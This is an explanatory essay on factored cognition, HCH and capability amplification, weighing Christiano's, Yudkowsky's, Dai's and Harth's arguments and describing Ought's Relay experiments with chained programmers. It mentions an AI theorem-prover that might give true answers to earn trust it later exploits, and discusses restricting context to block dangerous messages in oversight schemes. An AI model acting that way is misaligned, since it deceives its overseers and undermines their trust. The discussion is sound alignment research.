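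If the impoverished overseer is universal, the simple questions they can answer form a core for reasoning. A system that looked up their answers often enough could produce arbitrarily sophisticated thought. Christiano observed that if people are universal at all, some core must exist, because the set of all questions a person could articulate in a lifetime would be one. But a worker with fifteen minutes can't use that core, since some of its questions take years to ask. The argument needs a small core, and Christiano thought that finding one would require a better understanding of intelligence. He guessed that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance that it will use a core people understand, and a 50% chance that it will use a messy one learned from human examples.

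The word "eventually" sets no limit on the number of workers, and it doesn't guarantee that their answers converge to something good. Yudkowsky illustrated the second problem with a neural network that plays Go and finds somewhat better moves the longer it runs. One could train a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, run it for another 200, and repeat. If the original network stops improving, the later ones stop there too, because they get no outside information about which moves win. Amplification likewise relies only on the workers' own judgment, so it works only if that judgment would become very good in the limit.

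Yudkowsky accepted that a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos could do nice things, but Christiano's training method gives each simulated person only a single day. A reader of Christiano's earlier post on amplification was likewise optimistic about one human thinking for a long time, but noted that amplification requires the thinking to happen in a particular structure.

### What a universal tree would have to match

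Christiano tried to make the claim precise in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). Let C be any computation, such as a program trained to label photographs, and let A[C] be a question-answering system with slightly more power than C. We find out what A[C] believes by asking it, but we can use any reasonable interpretation of C's behaviour to decide what C believes. For example, if a chess program sacrifices a pawn, we might interpret it as believing that the resulting attack is worth more than the pawn.

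Now take an observer with expectations 𝔼, and write 𝔼¹ for A's expectations and 𝔼² for C's. A dominates C, from this observer's point of view, if

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In words, whatever the observer learns about both, they still go by A. If A puts the chance of rain at 70% and C puts it at 20%, the observer expects about 70%. The system is universal if A[C] dominates C for every C.

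This standard is demanding because C may have learned its ideas by searching through millions of candidate programs for one that fits the data. The workers must then catch up with ideas that nobody taught them. Christiano thought they could do this when C reasons by deduction from axioms. They can calculate how well the axioms explain past observations, conclude that the axioms are probably true, and follow the deductions one at a time. It is harder if C simulates, atom by atom, a room containing two people, Alice and Bob. The workers then have to find a hypothesis that connects the positions of atoms with what Alice is thinking.

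Christiano's hardest case is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers under certain constraints and reading the forecast from one corner. The other entries may reflect accurate beliefs about the world, but the workers have no argument for why the method works, so they have to infer that it does from its record and then figure out what each row stands for. Christiano was tentatively optimistic about systems that improve themselves by reasoning, since the workers could follow the reasoning, and much more worried about opaque computations that "just work". He gave no proof that HCH is universal, and called his discussion of these cases extremely informal.

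### Inventing Hessian-free optimisation

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name a bottleneck that Christiano's kind of system could not get past. The system consists of copies of one agent, each of which runs for at most a day in total. The agent is smart but starts out knowing only concrete arithmetic, and by the end of the day it can get as far as understanding algebra. Yudkowsky asked how such agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a machine learning technique.

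Training a neural network means changing its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its error. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives that gives how the slope of the error changes as the weights change. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so Hessian-free optimisation calculates only the table's effect in chosen directions, without ever writing out the table. This is enough to find a good next step.

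Yudkowsky admitted that Hessian-free optimisation was a slightly obsolete example, because nobody used it any more. He chose it because it has no simple metaphor. A person can grasp second derivatives by thinking of acceleration, but Yudkowsky knew of no similar metaphor that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in an engineering design. Even if one existed, someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

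Yudkowsky also ruled out passing the test by having the agents simply operate a Turing machine that runs some other, more intelligent program. Each agent would then be like an immortal dog trained to work the machine, and the dog's understanding would contribute nothing. This condition excludes exactly the kind of success that the universality theorems guarantee. He needed it because he was also asking whether the workers' good intentions would carry over to the whole, and he thought they could not if nobody understood what the whole was doing.

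A worker who knows only arithmetic can calculate a column of a network's Hessian if someone gives them two lists of slopes. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and its error is a² + 2ab + 3b². The slopes of the error in the two directions are 2a + 2b and 2a + 6b. At a = 1, b = 1 they are 4 and 8, and at a = 2, b = 1 they are 6 and 10. Subtracting gives 2 and 2, which is the first column of the Hessian, without anyone writing down the whole table. In a real network the step between the two points would be tiny, and the worker would also divide the differences by its size.

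So agents of this kind could carry out Hessian-free optimisation fairly easily. To invent it, some of them would have to ask how a slope changes when a weight changes, see that the answer is useful, and work out how to combine many such answers into a better step. Someone who has just learned algebra could ask the question about slopes, but the example does not show that anyone in the tree would think to ask it, or that whoever received the answer would know what to do with it.

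Yudkowsky thought the realistic version of the scheme would do even worse, because he understood Christiano to want agents somewhat less intelligent than an average person. He wasn't sure that a system of people with an IQ of 90 who each live for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel. This doubt differs from the one about calculus, because the wheel doesn't depend on a long chain of prior concepts, so a day is enough time to learn what it requires. If the tree failed to invent it, that would have to be because nobody had the idea, or because those who received a half-formed idea couldn't develop it. Yudkowsky offered his doubt as an intuition and gave no separate argument for it.

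Christiano had posed much the same problem two years earlier in *Capability amplification* (2016). He imagined a person who has never encountered calculus and has one day to work with copies of themselves to write a very good textbook on general relativity. The natural approach is for at least one copy to understand the theory, but perhaps nothing could get this person to understand it within a day. The understanding would then have to be spread over many copies, who would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano wrote that this "sounds like a hard problem."

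He called such a problem an obstruction. It divides all possible question-answerers into a weaker and a stronger group, such that no amount of amplification gets from the weaker group to the stronger. For experiments with people, he thought the most interesting candidate was a concept slightly too complicated for any one of them to understand alone. He noted that ordinary ways of collaborating mostly don't address this. A meeting or a lecture, for example, avoids the problem by giving somebody more time.

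The two men therefore agreed on the hard case but disagreed about how it would turn out. Christiano answered that the obvious way to convince Yudkowsky was to run the experiment. He would not attempt Hessian-free optimisation, since developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, but he expected to manage things that looked even harder to him. First he wanted Yudkowsky to say more precisely what would and wouldn't work. He said they disagreed about "the decomposability of cognitive work" and hoped to settle the matter by testing concrete, simple tasks on which their intuitions differed.

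### A problem from the middle of a textbook

In 2018 Stuhlmüller, of Ought, gave a simpler hard case: problems for which people usually learn concepts over a long period, such as an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. By then a reader has solved many easier exercises and built up conceptual structures and heuristics that make the new one manageable. Workers who open the book at that page lack those structures and heuristics.

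One exercise from a first course on groups is to prove that any group with a prime number of elements can be generated by a single element, meaning that repeatedly combining that element with itself produces every element of the group. A group is a set with a way of combining any two elements that is associative, has an identity element, and can always be undone. For example, the hours on a clock face form a group under addition. On a clock with seven hours, starting at 0 and repeatedly adding 3 gives 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4 and 0, which is every hour. On a clock with six hours, starting at 0 and repeatedly adding 2 gives only 2, 4 and 0.

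A student who has reached this exercise can solve it in a few lines. They take any element other than the identity and consider the smaller group it generates. Lagrange's theorem, which comes earlier, implies that the size of this group divides the size of the large one. The large group's size is prime, so its only divisors are 1 and itself. The smaller group has at least two elements, so it must be the whole group.

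Workers who had never studied groups would first have to write down what the student carries in their head. Ought suggested that they begin by analysing the relevant parts of the textbook into explicit statements of meaning. With pointers, the exercise might look like this:

```
#1 = "Every #2 whose #3 is #4 is #5."
#2 = "group: a set with an associative way of combining two
      elements, an identity, and an inverse for each element"
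#3 = "order: the number of elements in a #2"
#4 = "prime: greater than 1, with no divisors but 1 and itself"
#5 = "cyclic: some element of the #2 generates all the others"
```

Each definition may require others, and in a harder subject the chain could be dozens of levels deep. Other workers can then test implications. One might be asked "Does it follow from 'n divides 7' and 'n is greater than 1' that n is 7?" and answer yes without having heard of groups. Ought envisioned such tests for much larger statements, each
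 stored as a nested structure of pointers that no worker reads in full.

| What the student has built up | What the tree must write down |
|---|---|
| The meaning of the terms | Definitions, with pointers to the terms they use |
| Familiar examples, such as clocks | A list of examples and instructions for testing a claim on them |
| Theorems they can recall when needed | An index of theorems by what they assume and what they conclude |
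| A sense of whether a step is valid | Separate tests of whether one statement implies another |
| Habits from earlier exercises | A record of which methods worked on which kinds of problem |

The table becomes harder to fill in towards the bottom. The definitions and theorems are already in the book, but textbooks seldom state habits such as asking what a single element generates, which come from practice. A comment in the discussion of *Draft/WIP: The Working Memory Hypothesis re: Intellectual Progress* gives the example of prime numbers. Anyone can understand the definition at once, but it becomes clear why primes matter and how to use them only after one has played with the idea for a while and met some facts about it, such as that every whole number factors into primes in just one way.

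The tree could partly replace habit with search. If the book contains proofs of 50 results by this point and the solution uses four of them in order, there are 50⁴, or about six million, sequences to try. That is few for a tree with two billion workers, and most sequences would fail at the first step. For a proof that uses ten results, the number is about 10¹⁷. So search could cover short exercises, but for long ones the workers would need some guide to which steps are promising, and they lack that knowledge.

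Stuhlmüller acknowledged that the approach resembled classical AI research, which tried to represent knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. Ought hoped to succeed where that research had failed because it could accept exponentially large computations and use distillation to imitate them with much less computing. This helps if the earlier programs failed for lack of computing power, but much less if they failed because nobody could write down what an expert knows. Stuhlmüller said it was not entirely clear to him how to replace the reader's implicit learning with something explicit.

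### Abilities that need a large input

A worker may also know everything relevant but be unable to use that knowledge without seeing a lot of material together. An experienced editor who reads a whole manuscript may notice that the tone of its ending contradicts that of its opening, but couldn't notice this from a single page.

Christiano gave an artificial but exact example in *Capability amplification*. Suppose a person's brain contains a random rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits. The only way to learn the value for a string is to show it to the person, one bit per second, and ask. A procedure that lasts N seconds can't find the value for a string longer than N bits, so the limit for a day is 86,400 bits. Extra copies of the person don't help, because the value for a long string has nothing to do with the values for its parts. Christiano added that whether such an obstruction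 matters depends on what the information is about.

Real knowledge is rarely random in this way. Workers can find a contradiction between the first and last chapters of a book by summarising each chapter and comparing the summaries, provided the summaries include the conflicting details. The argument from large contexts is therefore strongest when nobody can know which details matter until they have seen everything.

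Christiano considered the case of knowledge about what people value. Someone who has only a day with a person may be unable to learn what that person values, however clever they are, because it might take long reflection or even neuroscience. He thought this obstacle might be real but was probably not important. An AI system with only a basic understanding of human values could still keep up with its competitors and remain under human control, and it could learn the rest later. Until then it would have to be especially conservative or risk doing terrible things.

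Restricting the workspace for security, as he proposed, makes the problem worse. In *Universality and security amplification*, he wanted each subquestion to be simpler than the question it came from, so that a dangerous message could not pass through unchanged. "When did this happen?" is a suitable subquestion because the worker can't tell whether it came from a question about the Great Depression or the Spanish flu. By his rough calculation, if every question has sixteen subquestions, each subquestion must leave out about five bits of information about the original. That makes an attack harder, but it also removes context that a worker might need to recognise that a date is surprising or that the question is a bad one.

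The formal definition of universality has this problem too. Christiano noted that limiting workers to small inputs takes away whatever they can do only with large ones, so the tree cannot be universal from the point of view of an unrestricted observer. He suggested judging it from a restricted point of view instead. A reader objected that nobody has a reason to trust a view poorer than their own. Christiano replied that you should be fairly happy with an AI system if you were convinced that, knowing little chemistry, you would expect it to turn out well, although it might still cause a disaster that a chemist would have foreseen. Whether that is reassuring depends on how much of the danger lies in subjects the restricted observer doesn't know. Christiano regarded the need for such an observer as a defect of his definition.

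### What notes, pointers and education can fix

The textbook exercise and the relativity problem combine two difficulties. A person needs time to learn a concept well enough to use it, and also needs to keep several concepts in mind at once, which more time does not necessarily make easier.

In *Complex ideas may be hard to learn in part because their components overflow working memory*, Andy Matuschak, a researcher who designs tools for learning, distinguishes ideas with few dependencies from ideas that depend on many new terms. A writer can explain that green means go and red means stop, then immediately state a rule about traffic lights. But people who have just met many new terms won't absorb much from a sentence that uses a lot of them, because they can't hold all the terms in mind at once and haven't had time to store them more durably. Extra time may not be enough, because people forget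 most of what they read.

Notes solve the problem of forgetting. In its simplest scheme, Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* has workers take turns at the same task, each leaving a partial answer for the next:

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

Here x is the task, H is a worker with fifteen minutes, and the number given to each worker is how many turns remain. The innermost worker starts from nothing, and the outermost gives the final answer. Ought considered this already much more powerful than a single worker, provided people can write and read the notes in the time they have.

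A worker's time limits how many new concepts they can use in one step. Suppose it takes two minutes to learn a concept from a note well enough to use it. A worker with fifteen minutes can learn seven concepts and has one minute left to think. If a step in the argument needs ten concepts together, this worker can't take it, however good the notes are. Somebody has to find a new concept that combines several of the old ones, as "group" combines three conditions in one word. Trained mathematicians do this routinely and can handle the result as a single item. Workers in the tree can pass on a combined concept once somebody has found it, but a newcomer may need longer to understand it than to understand any one of its parts.

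Pointers reduce how much a worker has to read, since a worker who needs only the fact that a group is cyclic can leave the definition closed. They don't help when a step depends on how the contents of several pointers interact, because then somebody has to open them together. Ought also considered follow-up questions, which let a worker ask what an answer meant, and workspaces that stay open so that later workers can keep improving an answer. Both reduce the damage from a bad first explanation, though each follow-up question may go to a different person.

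Another of Ought's mechanisms, reflection, lets a worker retrieve the whole tree of questions and answers and ask other workers to examine it. In principle, they could discover that fifty workers had each reinvented the same concept under a different name. But Ought noted that understanding a large computation piece by piece is probably hard for the same reasons as any other complex problem, so a tree might have to overcome its other weaknesses before it could use reflection to repair them.

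The easiest remedy is to hire better-educated workers, which resolves both examples as stated. The workers could already know calculus, and a tree of physicists could start the relativity textbook at once. But Christiano left calculus out to make the game hard, and it stands for concepts that nobody has yet, which education can't supply. If a tree is to go beyond what people know, or keep up with an AI system that has found its own concepts, even the best-educated workers will at some point lack a concept they need. Education lets the tree do more before it reaches that point, which may be enough for many useful tasks.

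Education helps workers less in the low-bandwidth version, where each sees only a few words. A physicist who reads only "Is #3 larger than #4?" has little chance to use their physics. Education therefore helps most in the version with large workspaces, which Christiano thought less secure.

### What would count as evidence

A test would need people who don't know a subject, problems that require knowing it, and a way to vary how long each person works. Suppose the problems are exercises from the middle of an unfamiliar textbook. A hundred hours of work could go to one person, to ten people for ten hours each, to a hundred people for an hour each, or to 400 people for fifteen minutes each. Both Christiano and Yudkowsky could accept that the 400 would do worst, since short sessions waste time on reading notes. They would disagree about what happens as the number of fifteen-minute workers rises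 to 4,000 and then 40,000.

If the results kept improving until they matched the single person's, that would support Christiano, even if the tree needed a hundred times as much work. The support would be stronger if the same notes then helped new workers with exercises the first group had never seen, because the tree would have built up something like the student's knowledge. If the results levelled off well below the single person's, and the records showed that workers spent nearly all their time reading, that would support Yudkowsky. Success only in groups where someone already knew the subject would also support Yudkowsky.

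The organisers would have to rule out successes in which they had unknowingly put the decisive idea into the instructions, or in which the workers had found the answer by trial and error because it was easy to check. Yudkowsky would also reject a success in which people followed rules whose purpose nobody understood. Such a result could still settle whether trees can do the task, without resolving his worry about intentions.

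Failure is harder to interpret, because even a tree of forty thousand workers may have been too small. But the claim becomes hard to believe if adding workers makes no difference at any size people can test. Ought's relay experiment, in which one person after another worked briefly on programming puzzles, tested a small part of this range.

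## Whether decomposition can replace intuition and insight

Even workers who know their subject well may be unable to split a problem, because people often have good ideas without going through subquestions they could name. Christiano's scheme depends on people finding such subquestions. OpenAI, where he worked on amplification, assumed that someone who can't do or judge a whole task can still look at a piece of it and identify clear smaller components. For example, a person defending a computer network can consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact.

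According to the argument from leaps, nobody can list the components of some problems in advance. An expert recognises what sort of answer such a problem must have from years of working on similar ones, but can't say which questions would have led a newcomer to the same idea. The usual example is the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who seemed to answer hard questions at once, in "magic flashes of intuition". Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, gave this example on a podcast that Rafael Harth quotes in *Intuition*, one of a sequence of posts on factored cognition.

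### Ramanujan and the house numbers

In one story, Ramanujan hears a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right, and the task is to find n and x. Ramanujan gave a continued fraction that solved every puzzle of this kind. He explained that he saw at once that the solution must be a continued fraction and asked himself which one. Then "the answer came to my mind".

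The solution takes a few lines. The numbers to the left of x add up to x(x − 1)/2, and those to the right to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. If these are equal, then

x² = n(n + 1)/2

Writing p for 2n + 1 and q for 2x turns this into p² − 2q² = 1, a case of Pell's equation. Its solutions come from the continued fraction for the square root of 2:

√2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)))

Cutting this off at successive points gives 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169 and 577/408. Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, solves the equation. The fraction 99/70 gives a street of 49 houses, one too few, and 577/408 gives n = 288 and x = 204.

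In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu used Ramanujan's story against Christiano's claim that HCH is universal. If it is, it should know at least as much as an AI theorem-prover that reasons as Ramanujan did. Zhu accepted that explicit steps are enough to verify Ramanujan's results, since later mathematicians have verified most of them. But he saw no reason to expect such steps to reproduce the intuitions behind them.

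A commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* argued that Ramanujan's flashes of insight are exaggerated. The commenter said an experienced mathematician could spot Pell's equation in about a minute and would then immediately think of continued fractions, because the connection is standard. The commenter also questioned the story that Ramanujan recognised a taxi's number, 1729, on the spot as the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two ways. Bruce Berndt, who has proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, reports that Ramanujan had written this fact down before he came to Cambridge. The commenter concluded that anything able to imitate today's best mathematicians should be able to imitate Ramanujan.

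That makes Ramanujan less mysterious, but it doesn't help the tree much, because today's best mathematicians have also spent thousands of hours learning to see such connections, and a worker in the tree has only fifteen minutes.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, was more worried about how much computation HCH would need. He guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the theorem-prover, work out why it succeeds, and then reason in the same way. Christiano had assumed that HCH could match any computation using a small constant multiple of that computation's resources. Dai thought the resources needed could easily grow faster than any polynomial, because the workers might first need new theory, such as a good account of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

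Christiano later answered that a universal reasoner may use an intuition "because it works". If the workers check the theorem-prover's past results and find them true, they can rely on the next one. They need to understand more only if the same intuition also suggests facts that nobody can check, or if the theorem-prover might be giving true answers to earn trust that it will later exploit. This answers Zhu's question about universality, because the tree may use an intuition that it can't reproduce. But the theorem-prover then supplies the ideas and the tree only judges them, so the answer gives no reason to think the workers could have found the results themselves.

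### Knowledge that becomes relevant later

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who applies neuroscience to AI safety, raised a different objection in a comment on Harth's sequence. He pictures a mind as millions of small routines that mostly do nothing until a situation they apply to comes up. A programmer can rely on the rough rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac because other routines become active when there is an exception, such as file paths. Byrnes compared this to a meeting where someone sits quietly until a colleague suggests an idea, then says they tried it last week without success. He was "cautiously pessimistic" because in factored cognition this person would present a report and leave the room before their knowledge mattered.

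Workers in a tree could partly make up for the lack of one person who remembers all the reports by checking each proposed idea against every stored report. But some conflicts appear only when several reports are read together, and a thousand reports form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. A person who remembers the reports can notice such a conflict without checking every combination.

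Harth had come to similar conclusions, though he told Byrnes that the problem might still be solvable. In *Intuition*, he argues that leaps like Ramanujan's are not a special way of thinking. People call a result intuitive when they can't explain how they reached it, but they are unaware of most of the steps their brains take. For example, nobody can observe how they work out where a thrown ball will land. Harth calls such single steps cognitive primitives. A chess professional has primitives for judging positions, and Ramanujan had a very powerful one for certain mathematical problems.

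This view makes things harder for factored cognition, because nobody can split a primitive into subquestions. The tree must either help its workers develop new primitives or manage with those they have. Developing new ones usually takes talent and long experience. Hiring experts gives the tree a good set of primitives to start with, but Harth doubts that the tree can add many more.

Harth compares a person at the top of HCH, who has an hour, with a person who thinks for a hundred years. Both divide problems into subproblems, since ordinary thought does that too. Someone choosing a present for a friend asks themselves what her hobbies are, then what she has complained about lately. But the person with a century can switch between asking and answering millions of times, and each answer can improve the next question. The person at the top of HCH doesn't have time for this, which Harth calls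 the alternating problem.

He makes the point with a simple model in which each answer increases a person's understanding by a fixed fraction c, so that after t questions it has grown by a factor of

f(t) = (1 + c)ᵗ

Suppose the person with an hour asks the tree 20 questions, and each excellent answer increases their understanding by 20%. Their understanding grows about 38-fold. The other person works alone and gains only 0.02% from each question, but overtakes them after about 18,000 questions and can keep going.

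But the person with an hour could write down what they have understood and pass it on. A commenter on Harth's sequence counted this as decomposition, though probably an inefficient form of it. In Harth's model, even if the next worker recovered only a tenth of the understanding from the notes, each worker would still get almost four times as far as the one before. The limit on HCH therefore depends on how much understanding is lost at each handover.

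One worker has to put each insight into text, and another has to understand it from that text. Harth calls this the translation problem and expects large losses. A worker can't pass on a primitive in text if learning it takes many examples. A worker may also discover something that matters more to the whole problem than the question they were asked, and leave it out of their answer because they can't tell that it matters.

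He concluded tentatively that HCH would not be superintelligent unless it could use brute force. He also gave an 85% chance that Ought would fail to show people solving something like the hardest exercise in a textbook when none of them knew the subject and each had at most thirty minutes. Before writing the sequence, he would have said 50 to 60%.

### Sentences that no worker reads whole

Language is a good test of the argument from leaps because nearly everyone has an intuitive skill with it. Stuhlmüller considered the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Any English speaker sees at once that "The dog is asleep" contradicts "The dog is chasing a cat". A worker could simply give the answer, but not for a language that none of the workers know. Ought therefore considered relying little on the workers' feel for language. The workers might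 start by calculating the meaning of each sentence from the meanings of all possible pairs of its sub-phrases. Stuhlmüller admitted that this would take far too much computing, and that finding the right decomposition is much harder than judging the sentences.

Dai made the same point about translation, an example that Christiano credits to him in *Universality and security amplification*. A program trained on pairs of sentences can translate well, and an expert can do better. But if no worker may see a whole sentence, the only way Dai could think of to match the program was for the workers to simulate its neural network by hand, each acting as a "human transistor" and ignoring everything they know about either language.

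Christiano thought workers could search through possible meanings instead. One worker would take the list of words and split it in two at every possible place. Others would list plausible meanings for each part, and others would judge which meanings fit together. They could judge this by asking whether a phrase is an idiom, how people use it in a large database of text, or what surprising consequences a reading would have. A worker could answer many of these questions without seeing the sentence.

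If the workers cut a twenty-word sentence and each resulting phrase in every possible place, down to single words, they ask for the meaning of a phrase 3¹⁹ times, or about 1.2 billion. But the sentence contains only 210 different phrases, so a system that stored the answers would need to ask just 210 of these questions, plus those about combining meanings. The full saving requires each phrase to have the same list of possible meanings wherever it occurs. The system can reuse fewer answers when meanings depend more on the surrounding text.

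Dai supplied a subtly ambiguous sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. It could mean that only some of the undisciplined children couldn't sit still, or that the undisciplined children in general couldn't. Christiano's decomposition produced the first reading. He thought finding the second would take a much deeper tree, and perhaps a search of a very large database for that way of speaking. Dai worried more broadly that someone with a shallow grasp of a language often doesn't notice an ambiguity, and so has no reason to ask about it.

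Dai also asked how the tree would learn from mistakes. When a neural network translates a sentence badly, training adjusts all the parts that contributed to the error. Another participant suggested tracing a wrong word back through the tree to the answer that caused it. Dai replied that a programmer who does this relies on a sense of the language, which the workers would lack, to see which intermediate result looks wrong.

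The same dispute arises over pictures. Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two people argue about what an image shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointed ears, then supports that by saying two lines meet at about 60 degrees, and so on down to a single pixel that a judge may check. He thought the honest player could win quite easily, which suggested that a tree could classify images too. Dai answered that this works only if people can state the difference between the categories. For example, few people could explain how they tell apart two acquaintances who look alike.

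Dai thought Christiano's fallback of learning the skill from outside sources, such as human experts, only moved the difficulty. If the system shows the experts large pieces of material, it risks corrupting them, while small pieces won't bring out everything they know.

### Replacing insight with search

Stuhlmüller thought Ought's main advantage over classical AI was that it could accept exponentially large computations. A tree could therefore try every possibility where an expert would pick the right one immediately.

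One of his examples is updating probabilities. Suppose a patient's condition depends on 30 facts that can each be true or false. The workers list every combination with its probability, delete those that conflict with the test results, and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one. This gives the exact answer, and each step is easy, but there are more than a billion combinations. An experienced doctor would consider only a few of them.

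Shah objected to Harth's conclusion because he saw no reason to rule out brute force. Amplification aims to imitate a tree of perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ people, or about 10³⁰. A perfect binary tree of this size is only a hundred levels deep. Shah thought that even a billion people would not have to reason anything like one person does. But the textbook exercise has 50 options at each step, so even 10³⁰ people could try every sequence only up to 17 steps.

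The model must also be able to learn the results of the search. Dai pointed out that acquiring one skill may first require another that is harder to learn. In 2018, machine learning could produce a good translator from pairs of sentences but, as far as he knew, could not produce a system that used linguistics to work out how to translate. A tree that relied on linguistics might therefore never reach the point where it could translate as well as existing programs. Christiano accepted this as a general restriction on his method. If the method succeeds, the finished model will be rather like the Ramanujan of the stories, because it will give the answer at once without going through the steps that justify it.

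### Asking how to approach the problem

Workers can often avoid an enormous search by first using the tree to look for a better method. Stuhlmüller noted that a larger budget for this meta-reasoning can completely change what they do next. The house puzzle is an example, where #1 is a pointer to the puzzle and #2 is a pointer to the approach.

```
One workspace for choosing the approach
  What approach should we take to #1?
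      #2 = "Try every n. Is n(n + 1)/2 a square?"
  What is the result of applying #2 to #1?
      451 checks, which find n = 288, x = 204

Four workspaces for choosing the approach
  What approach should we take to #1?
  ├── What is #1 as an equation?        x² = n(n + 1)/2
  ├── Does it have a standard form?     p² − 2q² = 1
  └── How do people solve that form?    start with p = 3, q = 2

and repeat a known rule
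  What is the result of applying #2 to #1?
      4 repetitions, which find n = 288, x = 204
```

The rule replaces p with 3p + 4q and q with 2p + 3q. Three repetitions give 577 and 408, and a fourth shows that the next street is too long. If each check or repetition takes one workspace, the first plan uses at least 453 workspaces, including the one at the root, and the second uses nine. For streets of up to a trillion houses, the first plan needs a trillion checks and the second needs 16 repetitions. The workers could also go up another level and ask how to look for approaches. They might learn to search reference works for similar equations before trying to invent a method.

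The second plan replaces Ramanujan's insight with algebra and a reference book. It works because people had already studied Pell's equation and written down how to solve it. For an equation that nobody had studied, the third subquestion would be a research problem.

Harth doubts that meta-reasoning helps much with such problems, because if good questions come from having answered earlier ones, finding the best questions should be about as hard as solving the problem. His own sequence of posts began with two subproblems that turned out to be bad choices, and he thinks he would not have realised this without writing it. Someone stuck halfway through a problem would have to ask a worker with fifteen minutes what to try next, and explain everything learned so far. A shorter summary would help only if the person writing it could already tell which details mattered.

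### Recognising a good idea

Search and meta-reasoning work best when a worker can easily recognise success. In the house puzzle, anyone who can multiply can check a proposed answer, so it doesn't matter that nearly all the guesses are wrong. Proofs are similar, because workers can check them one step at a time.

One of Harth's exercises is to prove that, for a linear map T on a seven-dimensional space, no power of T² + T + I is zero, where I is the map that leaves everything unchanged. The insight is to look at a direction that T only stretches, by some factor λ. In that direction, T² + T + I multiplies by λ² + λ + 1, which equals (λ + ½)² + ¾ and is always positive, so repeating the map never gives zero. Someone who could not have thought of this can still check the algebra. This makes Harth more optimistic about debate than about HCH, since the debaters supply the decomposition and the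 judge only has to check one piece of it.

Recognising that an idea is important is much harder than verifying that it is true. A tree could generate endless true equations, most of them useless. Ramanujan's notebooks contain brief remarks about "simple properties" and "similar outputs" that mathematicians recognised as deep results only in 2011 and 2012, nearly a century after he died. Workers could have verified such a remark soon after it was made, but they could not have seen its value without knowing what it connected to. Harth gives a smaller example from his own work. He believes that ideal debate, a central concept of his sequence, began as a footnote. A worker reporting only the answer to their question would have left that footnote out.

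The tree could test some ideas by giving a new concept to one group of workers, withholding it from another, and comparing how many problems each group solves. Mathematics has plenty of problems with checkable answers to use for this. There are hardly any for testing a new way of thinking about a city's transit system, so someone would have to judge that idea by considering the city as a whole.

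## Experiments with people who each saw only a piece

Between September 2018 and the end of 2019, Ought ran four sets of experiments with real people who had too little time, or saw too little of the material, to take in a whole problem. In the first set, participants passed programming problems along a chain. In the second, they answered exam questions through a tree of workspaces. In the third and fourth, they judged answers and arguments about texts they had not read. Ought described its 2018 sessions as exploratory. It was still learning which tasks, rules and software would make a fair test, and did not aim to provide substantial evidence for or against the hypothesis.

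### Ten minutes each on a programming problem

The first experiment, Relay, ran from September to November 2018. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document for notes and an editor for code, and then someone who had seen none of the earlier work took over. The chain ended when a player calculated the correct answer.

The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs and that checks answers automatically. One puzzle asks for the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of two or more positive whole numbers. For 5 there are six ways, from 4 + 1 to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, but for 100 there are more than 190 million, so a solver needs an idea before writing any code. Let p(n, k) be the number of ways to write n using numbers no larger than k. Each way either includes k or doesn't, so

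p(n, k) = p(n, k − 1) + p(n − k, k)

A few lines of code can use this rule to compute p(100, 100), and subtracting one to exclude 100 on its own gives the answer. A relay can split this work because a player can write the program without knowing why the rule is true. But someone first has to find the rule in ten minutes, including the time spent reading everyone else's notes.

In December 2018, Ought counted 98 users, who had made 281 attempts at 40 problems in about 47 hours. Ben Goldhaber, who built the software and led the project, later gave the figures as 103 programmers and 48 hours. In both accounts, the players solved four problems.

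Most of the 40 problems received very little work, which may partly explain why only four were solved. Forty-seven hours spread over 40 problems is about 70 minutes each, or seven turns. The organisers estimated that one of their players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone. The average problem therefore got about as much time as one person might have needed, and players who spent half of each turn reading would have left many problems unfinished. Some players could not have solved these problems alone either. The organisers ran no controlled comparison with people working alone, and concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient.

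Some chains did make steady progress. On a problem called Prize Strings, players built on one another's work and reached the right answer in three attempts. Seven people improved a solution to Empty Chairs without finishing it. On A Scoop of Blancmange, the answer after 13 attempts was wrong by only 0.00000001.

The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on Pandigital Step Numbers. The task is to count the numbers below a certain size that contain all ten digits and in which neighbouring digits always differ by one. The players' program tracked which digits a number had used so far, but one line failed to mark the first digit as used. The error was still there when the last player stopped, and it probably contributed to the failure. A program with this error should miss 9876543210, the only ten-digit number that qualifies, so a test on ten-digit numbers would have returned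 zero instead of one. But a player had to think of that test while trying to understand a long program written by strangers. Ought afterwards recommended several habits, including writing a check for each part of a solution, which later players can run without understanding the rest.

One player compared the experience to returning to a project of their own after dropping it for a while. Without good notes on what to do next, they had to work out what had already happened. Sometimes they opened a ten-page document with no clear next step, and in a few cases reading it took the whole ten minutes. They felt they made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job. For one problem about primes, the job was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime, which the player could do in one turn without understanding the whole problem.

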